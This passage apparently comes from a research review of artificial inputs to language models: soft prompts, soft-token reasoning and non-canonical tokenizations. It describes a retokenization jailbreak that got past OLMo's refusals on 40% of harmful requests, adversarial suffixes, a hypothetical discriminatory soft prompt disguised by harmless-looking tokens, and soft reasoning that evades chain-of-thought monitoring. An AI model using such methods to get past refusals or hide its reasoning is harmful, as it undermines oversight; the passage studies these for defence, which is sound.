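The gap between a vector and its nearest text was already familiar from soft prompts. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that a soft prompt can solve one task while its nearest tokens spell out instructions for another. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and minimized

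task loss + γ × distance to a chosen text

where γ sets how strongly the second term pulls the vectors towards the embeddings of that text. They used 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from a training corpus.

With γ at 0.01, the nearest tokens had an average word overlap of about 94% with the target texts. The soft prompts were only about 1.5% less accurate, in relative terms, than soft prompts of the same length trained without the distance term. One soft prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, while its nearest tokens spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another classified film reviews, while its nearest tokens spelled out a line of computer code.

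Making the nearest tokens spell out a correct description of the task lowered accuracy by 1.6%, about as much as making them spell out irrelevant text. The mismatch between text and task was easier to produce in larger models. On film reviews, the drop in accuracy shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

This is possible because each token is the nearest one for a whole region of vectors. In the three-token language with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (−1, 0), the points (1.001, 0) and (5, 1) both have A as their nearest token, even though (5, 1) is more than four units from A. An optimizer can move a vector anywhere within A's region to improve the task score, and the vector will still be read as "A". Every layer of the model acts on the difference between that vector and the real token, so even small movements can have a large effect.

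Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for mismatches, starting each search at the target text's embeddings. Their result shows that mismatched soft prompts exist near almost any text that isn't very short, but not how often ordinary training produces them. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that the nearest tokens to ordinary soft prompts are also gibberish, and that using those tokens as a prompt loses all of the soft prompt's advantage.

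Khashabi and colleagues also describe how a company could abuse this. It could sell a soft prompt that makes a model discriminate against a minority when ranking job applications, and show customers the prompt's nearest tokens, which look harmless.

### Describing a vector in words

Since 2024, several groups have used language models to describe soft prompts instead of reading them one vector at a time. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, ran a soft prompt through a model, copied the resulting activations into a second run set up to write a task description, and let the model finish the text. For simple classification tasks, this often gave an accurate description with all the right labels. The descriptions were better for soft prompts that performed better. The descriptions were not meant to replace the soft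 prompts, and Ramati and colleagues note that using them as prompts doesn't necessarily make the model output the labels.

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to translate soft prompts into text, then tested the translations as prompts. On new tasks, the soft prompts scored 0.70 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. The translations scored 0.22, about 32% of that, compared with 13% for the earlier method of Ramati and colleagues. The translations also worked on GPT-4o-mini, a different company's model, so their effect was not specific to Llama.

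Better translation alone probably won't close the rest of the gap, because the original human-written task instructions did only somewhat better than the translations. A soft prompt trained on hundreds of examples may encode the expected wording and format of the answers, which a short instruction doesn't convey. Kongsomjit and colleagues also had no descriptions of how their soft prompts worked, so they trained the translator on task descriptions. It learned to name the task a soft prompt solves, but not to explain how the prompt solves it.

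In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) report the closest match in behaviour between text and an artificial input. They trained a new word embedding for each of seven behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, such as giving short, flattering or wrong answers. They then asked the model what each new word meant and put its description in the prompt in place of the embedding. Across the seven behaviours, the embeddings closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples, long descriptions closed 83%, and the best one-word synonyms closed 39%.

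A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote those long descriptions after reading Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. The answers could themselves display the trained behaviour, so Gemini may have partly described what it saw in them. The method also failed for one behaviour, frequent use of the word "like", where the vector closed the whole gap but the description closed only 32% of it.

Some of the synonyms made no sense to people. For a vector that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma's synonym was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened Gemini's answers. A search that accepts only sensible-looking text would have rejected "lack", even though the word partly reproduces the vector's effect.

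Hewitt and colleagues compared behaviour but did not check whether the description and the vector led to similar activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did compare activations in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe an activation in text and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The rebuilt vectors captured 60 to 80% of the variation among activations in three Claude models.

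The description is still not a prompt that produces the activation, since the original model would not compute the same activation on reading it. The second model is specially trained to turn descriptions into vectors. Descriptions can also get details wrong, such as naming a king whom a passage about a historical dynasty never mentions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score compares vectors and doesn't test whether the description is true.

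In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied these tools to artificial vectors. They added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in "king" − "man" + "woman", and checked whether the description of the result mentioned "queen". In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, 80 to 87% of descriptions contained the expected word when the activations came from the words' own positions. The subtracted word almost never appeared. The describing model had been trained only on natural activations, so its ability to describe activations carried over to vectors that text would probably not produce.

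However, a vector can have a readable description without being close to anything natural. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rescale every vector to a standard length before describing it, so a vector of ordinary length and one a hundred times as long in the same direction become identical.

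## Reasoning with blended tokens instead of sampled ones

Most current language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. Several groups have tried using soft tokens for these steps instead of sampled ones, hoping this would let the model follow several lines of reasoning at once.

### Soft Thinking and Coconut

In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) tried this on models trained only on real tokens. During the chain of thought, each new input is the soft token pE, without added noise. In practice they keep only the 10 or 15 most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities. When the end-of-thinking marker becomes the most likely token, the model switches to ordinary tokens to write its answer.

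Their argument for the method starts from the probability of an answer y to a question x, which is an average over all possible next tokens t:

p(y | x) = Σ p(t | x) p(y | x, t)

Ordinary sampling picks one token and drops the rest. Soft Thinking averages the input embeddings at every step instead of averaging the outputs. The two averages agree if the model's output changes linearly as its input moves from one embedding to another. Suppose token A always leads to the answer 7, token B never does, and the model gives A a probability of 60%. Averaging the outputs gives the answer 7 a probability of 60%, but if the model treats the blended input as A, it will answer 7 every time. Zhang and colleagues assume linearity as an approximation, and much of the later dispute is about how bad that approximation is.

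Zhang and colleagues reported that their method raised the average accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, from 83.84% to 86.32% on four mathematics and science benchmarks, with 11.6% fewer tokens used for reasoning. However, the method includes a stopping rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for a set number of steps in a row. Without the rule, the models tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar inputs. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, QwQ-32B scored 83.33% with Cold Stop, 73.33% without it, and 76.88% with ordinary sampling, which had no such rule. The stopping rule may therefore explain more of the gain than the blended tokens do.

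Coconut, introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), skips the vocabulary and feeds the last layer's activation back in as the next input. The model has to be trained to do this, starting with written reasoning and replacing the written steps with these activations one at a time. When Zhang and colleagues fed activations back into QwQ-32B without any such training, the model solved none of the AIME problems and ran to the length limit every time.

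### What untrained models do with a soft token

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested Soft Thinking on three 32-billion-parameter models and eight benchmarks in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, and found that it did worse than sampling tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Greedy" means always taking the most likely token, and the last column gives results with added noise, described below.

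| Model | Sampled tokens | Greedy tokens | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.57 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 82.64 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 76.85 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

Wu and colleagues describe their version as ending reasoning only when the end-of-thinking marker becomes the most likely token, so Cold Stop may explain part of their disagreement with Zhang and colleagues.

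To find out what the models were doing, the researchers collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B. At each step, they ran the model on the soft token, on its most likely component alone, and on its second most likely component alone, then compared the next-token predictions. The soft token's predictions were nearly identical to those from the most likely component, and often had almost nothing in common with those from the second.

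This comparison is limited evidence because most of the soft tokens were barely blended. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) measured an average entropy of 0.18 nats for the blending weights in QwQ-32B, about the entropy of a 96/4 split between two tokens. Any model would treat such a blend much like its main token. They also found that many blends combined tokens such as "(" and "{", which are different ways of writing a step rather than different lines of reasoning.

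A second experiment by Wu and colleagues avoids the problem. They picked steps where the top two tokens led to very different predictions, and set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to activations from earlier layers to show which tokens those activations would predict. For the first two or three layers, the activations showed signs of both continuations. After that, the more likely token's continuation dominated and the other faded.

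Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, went further by also choosing which words to blend. One soft token gave half its weight to a word for something red (such as "blood") and a quarter each to words for something green and something blue. A model that preserved the blend would answer "red" half the time when asked the token's colour, but the average probability of "red" was 99.5%.

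Backour also tracked two-word blends through the layers of eight models. If h(w) is the activation when the first word has weight w, the recovered weight α(w) is how far h(w) lies along the line from h(0) to h(1). A model that preserves blends has α(w) = w. On a scale where 1 means perfect preservation and 0 means a sudden switch at w = 0.5, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.632 and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.130. The same architectures with random parameters scored 0.818 and 0.611. Some of the distortion therefore comes from the architecture, but training adds a lot more. Distortion was generally worse in larger models.

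### Feedback makes small differences grow

Even a network that preserved blends perfectly through its layers would have trouble preserving them over many steps. The final softmax exponentiates the scores, so averaging two sets of scores with weights w and 1 − w multiplies the corresponding probabilities, raised to those powers, instead of averaging them. The model then uses the result to make its next soft token, so any distortion carries over to the next step.

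Backour analyses a simplified case with two tokens, A and B. Let u be A's weight minus B's, so that u is 0 for an even blend and 1 for pure A. If neither token has an overall advantage, each step changes u to

tanh(Lu / 2)

Here L measures how differently the model would continue after A and after B. When L is above 2, small differences between the two tokens' weights grow. With L = 4, a 55/45 blend becomes roughly 60/40, 69/31, 82/18, 93/7 and 97/3 over five steps. When L is below 2, the differences shrink, and blends of 70/30 and 30/70 both approach 50/50. The blend then still contains both tokens but no longer indicates which one started with more weight.

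L stayed mostly above 2 in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. Raising the temperature lowers the effective L, but Backour found that this only replaced the first failure with the second. The calculation deliberately removes distortion from the rest of the network, so it identifies one cause of collapse but doesn't show how much that cause contributes in actual use.

### What noise changed

Wu and colleagues reasoned that if the likeliest token always wins, Soft Thinking is close to greedy decoding. The chains of thought did resemble greedy ones more than sampled ones, although the resemblance faded as they went on. Wu and colleagues therefore added randomness to the blending weights. Their more successful method draws a random number gᵢ for each token from a Gumbel distribution and sets

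weightᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Suppose A has a probability of 60% and B 40%, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.0. With τ = 0.5, the weights become 31% for A and 69% for B. Over many draws, each token receives the largest weight at a rate equal to its probability. As τ approaches zero, the blend becomes a single token and the method becomes ordinary sampling.

This noise raised average accuracy by 3 to 7.4 points over plain soft tokens (see the table). The improvement over ordinary sampling was only 0.4 to 1.1 points, and Wu and colleagues chose τ after trying seven values. The noise mostly restored the variety that soft tokens had removed, and didn't make the models follow several lines of reasoning at once.

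### Training on noisy soft tokens

Butt and colleagues needed noise for a different reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Plain soft tokens give the same chain of thought every time, so there is nothing to compare. They therefore fed in

noisy soft token = pE + σε

where ε is Gaussian noise, and chose σ to make the noise about a third (0.33) of the size of a typical embedding. Up to a constant, the log-probability of a noisy token h is −‖h − pE‖² / (2σ²), which training can increase or decrease by changing p. In the three-token language, suppose noise moves a blend from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.3) and the final answer is correct. Training then moves the blend towards (0.7, 0.3), which means raising A's probability.

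The researchers compared three training modes. Ordinary training sampled real tokens, soft training used noisy blends of tokens at a temperature of 0.5, and "fuzzy" training used a temperature of 0.0001, which leaves essentially one token plus noise. They tested each model in six ways, using ordinary, soft or fuzzy tokens for the chain of thought, each with and without randomness. The models always wrote their answers in ordinary tokens.

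The experiments covered five of the nine possible pairings of three models with three training sets. Llama 3.2 3B was trained separately on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and DeepScaleR (a larger mixed collection). Llama 3.1 8B was trained only on GSM8K, and Qwen 2.5 3B only on MATH. Each pairing had three runs.

The next table gives results on MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems, when models use ordinary tokens at inference. Each cell lists the percentage of problems solved in one greedy attempt, then the percentage solved at least once in 32 sampled attempts.

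| Model and training set | Before training | Ordinary training | Fuzzy training | Soft training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 38.0 / 82.0 | 34.6 / 72.4 | 42.6 / 83.2 | 43.5 / 84.8 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 48.5 / 81.5 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.6 / 78.1 | 46.5 / 83.3 | 44.7 / 80.6 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 44.4 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 45.4 | 44.6 / 83.1 | 44.7 / 83.9 |
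| Qwen 3B, MATH | 29.0 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 83.6 | 58.1 / 84.4 | 54.7 / 84.4 |

(Qwen's low starting score on one attempt is partly due to the prompt format.)

Butt and colleagues conclude that the training modes perform about equally when a model gets one attempt, and that soft and fuzzy training are better when it gets 32. The first claim holds on the GSM8K test set, where the modes differed by about three points at most. On MATH-500, there were large differences in both directions. Soft training was 4 to 5 points behind in three of the five rows and far ahead in the two rows where the models had trained on GSM8K. The difference was largest in the Llama 8B row, where ordinary training more than halved the model's score while soft and fuzzy training left it almost unchanged.

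Soft training's advantage with 32 attempts is more consistent, although Qwen scored lower after soft training (58.5%) than after ordinary training (61.1%) on OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems. But Llama 3B already solved 82.0% of MATH-500 in 32 attempts before either kind of training. Ordinary training on MATH reduced this to 78.7%, and soft training left it at 82.2%. So in that case soft training mostly avoided a loss of variety and did not extend what the model could solve.

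Fuzzy training did about as well as soft training, even though its inputs contain almost no blending. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the noise rather than from mixing tokens. The amount of noise mattered little up to the size of a typical embedding. At three times that size, Llama 3B's greedy score on GSM8K fell to 65.4%, below the 71.4% it had before training.

### Ordinary tokens at inference

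The models generally did best when run with ordinary tokens, however they had been trained. After soft training on GSM8K, Llama 3B solved 77.2% of the test problems with ordinary tokens and 74.5% with soft ones, using greedy decoding. It solved 97.9% and 94.2% at least once in 32 attempts. The 32-attempt comparison isn't entirely fair, because sampling ordinary tokens at a temperature of 1 and adding Gaussian noise to soft ones may not produce the same amount of variety.

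The models learned with vectors outside the vocabulary and kept their skill when Butt and colleagues removed those vectors. This is direct evidence that skills learned on inputs no text can produce can carry over to text. However, the noisy inputs were still fairly close to natural ones, and the answers were ordinary text throughout training, so the result doesn't show that training on other artificial inputs would carry over equally well.

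Soft and fuzzy training also changed the models less outside mathematics than ordinary training did. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Llama 8B's negative log-likelihood for the correct answer (lower is better) was 2.82 before training, 3.13 after ordinary training and 2.82 after soft training. Qwen's rose from 4.67 to 5.62 after ordinary training, 4.74 after fuzzy training and 5.49 after soft training, though the soft training runs differed widely. Accuracy barely changed in any mode, so the differences were mainly in how much probability the models gave to correct answers.

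Part of this may be because soft training changes a model less overall. Llama 3B gained 11.1 points on MATH-500 from ordinary training on MATH and only 6.5 from soft training. But smaller changes can't be the whole explanation, because soft training on GSM8K gave larger gains on MATH-500 than ordinary training did. Comparing models that had improved equally on mathematics would be a better test.

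### SofT-GRPO and learned vectors

Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SofT-GRPO* that Gaussian noise is unsuitable. In the three-token language, it could move the blend from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.5), which lies outside the triangle. No set of probabilities produces that point, so the model can't learn to reproduce it. Real models also have the opposite problem. Their tokens far outnumber the embedding's dimensions, so many sets of probabilities give the same vector. *SofT-GRPO* therefore adds Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities, as Wu and colleagues did, and trains on the likelihood of that noise.

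Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, SofT-GRPO beat ordinary training by an average of 0.13 points on one attempt and 2.19 points on 32 attempts. Some of the benchmarks are so small that, for the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, solving four more competition problems accounted for about 2.5 points of the 2.8-point gain on 32 attempts.

Zheng and colleagues also report outperforming Butt and colleagues on MATH-500 with Llama 3B, by 83.4% to 77.9% on 32 attempts. The 77.9% comes from Butt and colleagues' soft-trained model using soft tokens at inference, which was not its best setting. Their fuzzy-trained model reached 83.3% with ordinary tokens. The two studies also allowed very different lengths of reasoning, so these results don't show which noise is better. In a more controlled test, Zheng and colleagues replaced the Gumbel noise in their own method with Gaussian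 noise, and average accuracy on one attempt fell from 61.4% to 53.8%. But they added the Gaussian noise to the probabilities, while Butt and colleagues added theirs to the embeddings and found that noise on the token scores worked poorly.

The groups also disagree about how close the inputs must stay to real tokens. SofT-GRPO uses τ = 0.1, so most blends are nearly single tokens. When Zheng and colleagues raised τ to 0.25, training collapsed, and they suspect that the inputs had moved too far from the token embeddings. But Butt and colleagues' models tolerated noise as large as the embeddings themselves.

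Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, dropped the requirement that inputs be blends of tokens. Their model mixes 12,000 to 25,000 learned vectors, which start as copies of common tokens' embeddings and change during training. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the method solved 86.2% of problems in 32 attempts, compared with 85.2% for SofT-GRPO. But on one attempt it solved 57.3%, compared with 61.4% for SofT-GRPO.

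Training only the new vectors, with the rest of the model frozen, worked less well than training both together. The model solved 70.0% of AIME 2024 problems in 32 attempts with only the vectors trained, compared with 80.0% with both trained. The learned vectors were also specialized. On a programming benchmark, the model solved 54.0% of tasks in one attempt with them and 70.0% when Koriagin and colleagues switched back to soft tokens made from the full vocabulary.

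### Meeting soft tokens for the first time

Wu et al. and Backour tested models whose training had never rewarded keeping a blend intact, so their results are weak evidence of what a model could do with soft tokens after training on them. Treating 60% A and 40% B as A is a reasonable response to a kind of input that was absent from training.

Training doesn't guarantee that a model will use blends either. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Coconut on a puzzle that requires following links between made-up categories, where exploring several routes at once should help. GPT-2 models that learned Coconut after ordinary pretraining solved 99.0% of the puzzles, both with the continuous thoughts and with them removed. Across four such models, removing the thoughts lowered the score by at most one point, because the models had learned to get the answer directly from the question.

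A small two-layer model behaved differently when it was trained with continuous thoughts from the start on a simplified version of the puzzle. It solved 94.5% with its continuous thoughts and 13.8% without them. Its activations also gave substantial probability to several next steps at once. This is good evidence that a transformer can hold several lines of reasoning in one vector, at least for a toy problem with a 40-symbol vocabulary. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not test models trained by reinforcement learning on soft tokens, and the accuracy gains from that training don't show that the models explore in parallel. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, their trained model gave high weight to both "Yeah" and "No" in one soft token, but a blend at the input can still collapse within a few layers.

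### What mathematics scores say about alignment

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and the reward in these studies depends on that check. The program is never given soft tokens, so no reward model has to score them. But a correct answer doesn't show whether the model would refuse a dangerous request, admit a mistake or behave the same way when nobody is checking. Such behaviour could depend more or less on the form of the input than arithmetic does, so alignment researchers would have to test it separately after switching back to ordinary tokens.

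Solving a problem once in 32 attempts is a success in mathematics, but a single harmful response in 32 can be a failure in safety. A model that gives a harmful response 1% of the time has about a 28% chance of giving at least one in 32 independent attempts. The variety that soft training preserves could therefore be a drawback if it includes bad behaviour. Leaving other predictions alone is useful when a developer wants to improve a model's mathematics without disturbing its safety training, but could be unhelpful when the aim is to change the model's behaviour everywhere.

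Soft tokens also make reasoning harder to monitor. Zhang and colleagues wrote down the likeliest token at each step of a soft chain of thought and found the result clear. This transcript captures most of what matters if the model ignores the other tokens, as models not trained on soft tokens mostly do. If training taught a model to use the whole blend, the transcript would omit the alternatives it was using. Backour notes that better latent reasoning would make monitoring and interpretability more important for this reason. Butt and colleagues recommend training on soft tokens and deploying with ordinary ones for accuracy, which also leaves a chain of thought that people can read.

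## Familiar text in unfamiliar tokenizations

Non-canonical tokenizations are less artificial than soft tokens or steered activations, because the text is ordinary and only its division into tokens differs from what the model saw in training.

### Counting the tokenizations of a word

The word "cat" can be split or not at each of the two gaps between its letters, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 possible tokenizations: cat, c|at, ca|t and c|a|t. All four are valid if every piece is in the vocabulary. A word of n letters has up to 2^(n−1) tokenizations, and the counts for separate words multiply, so a text of twenty words with four tokenizations each has 4²⁰, or about a trillion.

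Many ways of cutting a longer word leave pieces that aren't tokens. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution" with a toy vocabulary that contains the single letters, "re", "ol", "ution" and the whole word. There are 512 ways to cut ten letters, but only nine of them use only pieces from this vocabulary: the whole word, and the eight combinations that come from splitting or keeping "re", "ol" and "ution". To give all nine an equal chance, a program counts how many tokenizations start with each possible first token. Four start with "re", four start with "r", and one is the whole word, so the program picks these with probabilities 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. It repeats this for the rest of the word.

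Retokenization is useful to experimenters because the right answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how a program splits it into tokens. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, point out that typos and paraphrases lack this advantage, because they change the text as well as the tokens. If a model answers differently after a typo, the cause could be the new tokens or the new spelling.

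### How much ability survives

*Broken Tokens?* tested three chat models on 20 English benchmarks, with prompts tokenized either randomly or character by character. The table shows the average share of its original score that each model kept.

| Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

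These percentages somewhat overstate how well the models understood the inputs, because eleven of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and a model can get some answers right by guessing. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, random tokenization cut OLMo's score from 77.0% to 39.6%. OLMo kept about half its score, but guessing alone would score around 25%. Qwen lost only 1.8 points on the same questions.

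Some non-canonical tokenizations even improve accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number from the left, so a million becomes 100|000|0. When the researchers grouped them from the right instead, as people do with commas, accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting program code into characters raised the model's accuracy at describing it from 68.6% to 82.9%.

The models seem to treat an oddly split word as a misspelled one. Both the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat such a word correctly about nine times in ten. But when given an oddly split word and a real misspelling and asked which contained a spelling mistake, they did little better than chance. This would explain why, elsewhere in the paper, base models respond to character-level prompts with garbled text. A base model continues a document in the same style, so it should follow apparent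 misspellings with more of them. A chat model has learned to answer fluently even when the user writes badly.

Jain and colleagues found that the internal differences shrink during training but don't disappear. They followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining and measured how far retokenizing a prompt moved the activation at its last token. The shift shrank in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew. That layer differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step, which explains the growth. The remaining differences affect what the model writes. The chat version solved a few programming problems only when the prompt had a non-canonical tokenization, although ordinary sampling solved more problems overall.

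English is a favourable case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran six benchmarks in 27 languages. With random tokenization, Llama-3.1-8B's scores fell by an average of 23.8%, while Gemma-3-12B's fell by 9.9% and Qwen3-8B's by 11.4%. Losses tended to be larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Non-canonical tokenizations are usually longer, which could itself lower scores, so Ghosh and Jyothi also tested ones within 5% of the canonical length and found that most of the loss remained.

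Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on many tokenizations of English science questions and tested it in all the languages. With the best recipe, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly tokenized questions and from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonically tokenized ones. The relative loss from retokenizing was 8.5% before training and 8.6% after, so the model got better at the task without getting less sensitive to tokenization, although Ghosh and Jyothi describe the gain on randomly tokenized questions as better robustness.

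All of these models are small by current standards. In the Qwen3 family, the loss on a reading test fell from 14.6% at 4 billion parameters to 10.8% at 14 billion, so the largest models may well lose less.

### Where refusal fails

An average over benchmarks is a poor guide to the effect of the worst tokenization of a particular prompt. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, split one token at a time in 20 sentences and measured how this changed the log-probability that the base version of OLMo-2-7B gave to a continuation. Over 526 possible splits, the median change was a drop of 0.11 nats, which makes the continuation about 10% less likely. Around four splits in ten made it more likely. But splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in one sentence lowered the log-probability by 4.02 nats, making the continuation about 56 times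 less likely.

They then tested whether the chat version would refuse 200 harmful requests. It gave no unsafe answers when the requests had their canonical tokenization, but it gave unsafe answers to 40% of them when an automated search chose the tokenization of each request. Another language model judged the answers and probably inflated this figure. In a hand-checked sample from an earlier version of the experiment, only 39 of 56 responses that it had labeled unsafe were harmful.

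To see what had changed inside the model, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes, which are simple classifiers that take an activation as input. One separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other sorted harmful requests by topic. They fitted both on canonical prompts and applied them, unchanged, to 63 other harmful requests.

| Tokenization | Recognized as harmful | Correct topic |
|---|---|---|
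| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many extra tokens as the search added | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Chosen by the search | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random splitting weakened both the signal that normally leads the model to refuse and the signal for what the request is about. The search then roughly halved what remained of the refusal signal but did not further weaken the topic signal.

A probe only shows a correlation, so Wolf and colleagues also tested whether restoring the signal would bring back refusals. They computed a refusal vector from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts and added it to the model's activations on 80 retokenized requests that had produced unsafe answers. The model refused 78.7% of them, while a random vector of the same length produced no refusals. The mechanism that produces refusals therefore still works, but the retokenized prompts don't trigger it.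 However, the vector also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts, so the test doesn't show that the missing signal was specific to these requests.

### Training for consistent behaviour

Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour on canonical prompts as the target. Wolf and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original model and gave it the canonical prompt. The model in training received the same prompt in eight random tokenizations as well as the canonical one. For each version they computed d, the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, summed over a response that the frozen copy had written. In their main setup, the loss for a prompt was

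(d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3

where d₀ is the divergence on the canonical version and d₁ and d₂ are the two largest among the other eight. The first term discourages the model from changing its normal behaviour, and the other two pull its worst cases towards it. Nobody has to label a request as harmful or write a refusal.

The method retokenizes the prompt but never the response. Wolf and colleagues prove that retokenizing responses would raise the lowest achievable loss. If each response in the training data appeared in one of four equally likely tokenizations, the best a model could do is spread its probability evenly over all four, which adds log 4, or about 1.39 nats, to that loss. The model would also learn to write oddly split text. In one model trained on retokenized prompts and responses, about 92% of the output tokens were non-canonical. Retokenizing only the prompt does not raise the lowest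 achievable loss, because the prompt's text is unchanged and so the ideal response is the same.

After this training, OLMo's rate of unsafe answers under the search fell from 0.400 to 0.020, averaged over three training runs. The search started afresh against each trained model, so the models didn't just learn to resist old tokenizations. The harmfulness probe, still fitted to the original model, now classified 92.1% of the requests as harmful.

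The training had to include heavily fragmented prompts. The random tokenizations had 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical ones on average. With a sampler that split the text less, giving 1.28 times as many tokens, the failure rate was 0.165. Similar training with only canonical prompts left the failure rate at 0.325.

The training also had to include harmful requests, which made up a little over a quarter of the prompts. Training on harmless prompts alone gave a failure rate of 0.315, even though it reduced the distance between the last-layer activations for retokenized and canonical harmful requests by about three quarters. An activation can therefore move most of the way back to its natural position without a matching recovery in behaviour, which is another reason not to judge an artificial input by distance alone.

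More tokenizations per prompt didn't make up for having fewer prompts. When Llama-3.2-3B sampled its responses, cutting the number of distinct prompts to an eighth raised the failure rate from 0.022 to 0.060. Giving each remaining prompt eight times as many tokenizations raised it further, to 0.206.

### What carried over

The training carried over to misspelled requests, though it had included none. Random spelling errors raised the original model's rate of unsafe answers from zero to 0.195, while the trained model's rate stayed at zero. This fits the idea that models treat odd tokenizations as misspellings.

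It did not reliably carry over to adversarial suffixes, optimized strings that an attacker appends to a request. The table below gives failure rates under one such attack for the main method, which matches output probabilities, and for a variant that matches activations at the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Before training | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.410 | 0.225 | 0.170 |
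| Gemma-3-4B | 0.465 | 0.735 | 0.245 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.655 | 0.816 | 0.455 |

Matching outputs made two of the three models more vulnerable. Matching activations helped all three, but the Gemma result is doubtful. In that test, 41% of the trained model's responses were degenerate text, such as one repeated token, and Wolf and colleagues counted these as safe. Under the judge's original scores, the failure rate was 0.640, higher than before training.

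The training also made the models less capable. The proof shows that an ideal model loses nothing by training on retokenized prompts, but a real model with a limited training run can lose ability. Matching outputs lowered OLMo's scores on three standard benchmarks by 3 to 5 points and Llama's score for following instructions by about 22 points. Matching activations lowered Gemma's score on school word problems by 54 points.

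### Training on random tokenizations

Steger and colleagues used ordinary supervised training, with correct answers as targets, and split the questions into tokens at random. Their main task was answering questions about the letters in words. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 94.0% after fine-tuning on canonically tokenized questions, but lost 29.8 points when the test questions had random tokenizations. After fine-tuning on moderately split questions, it lost about half a point on random tokenizations and did just as well on canonical ones. When a search picked the worst tokenization it could find, the canonically trained model scored 6.1%, while the best model trained on random tokenizations scored 69.6%.

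StochasTok, an existing method for sampling tokenizations, repeatedly splits one token into two. It can never turn "revolution" into re|vol|ution, because the first split would leave "revol" or "volution", neither of which is in the vocabulary. Sampling evenly from all tokenizations with a given number of splits includes such cases, and it protected better against the search than StochasTok did. Random tokenization during pretraining alone helped only mildly in a small model, and so did putting retokenized examples in the prompt.

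Steger and colleagues recommend random tokenization for fine-tuning in general. They tested it only on question answering, but Wolf and colleagues' results give the advice some support on safety. Fine-tuning OLMo on ordinary harmless instructions raised its failure rate under the search from 0.400 to 0.500. When the instructions were retokenized during that training, the rate was 0.410 with light splitting and 0.330 with heavy splitting. Retokenizing thus prevented the damage from fine-tuning, but both rates are far above the 0.020 achieved by including harmful requests.

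### The round-trip check

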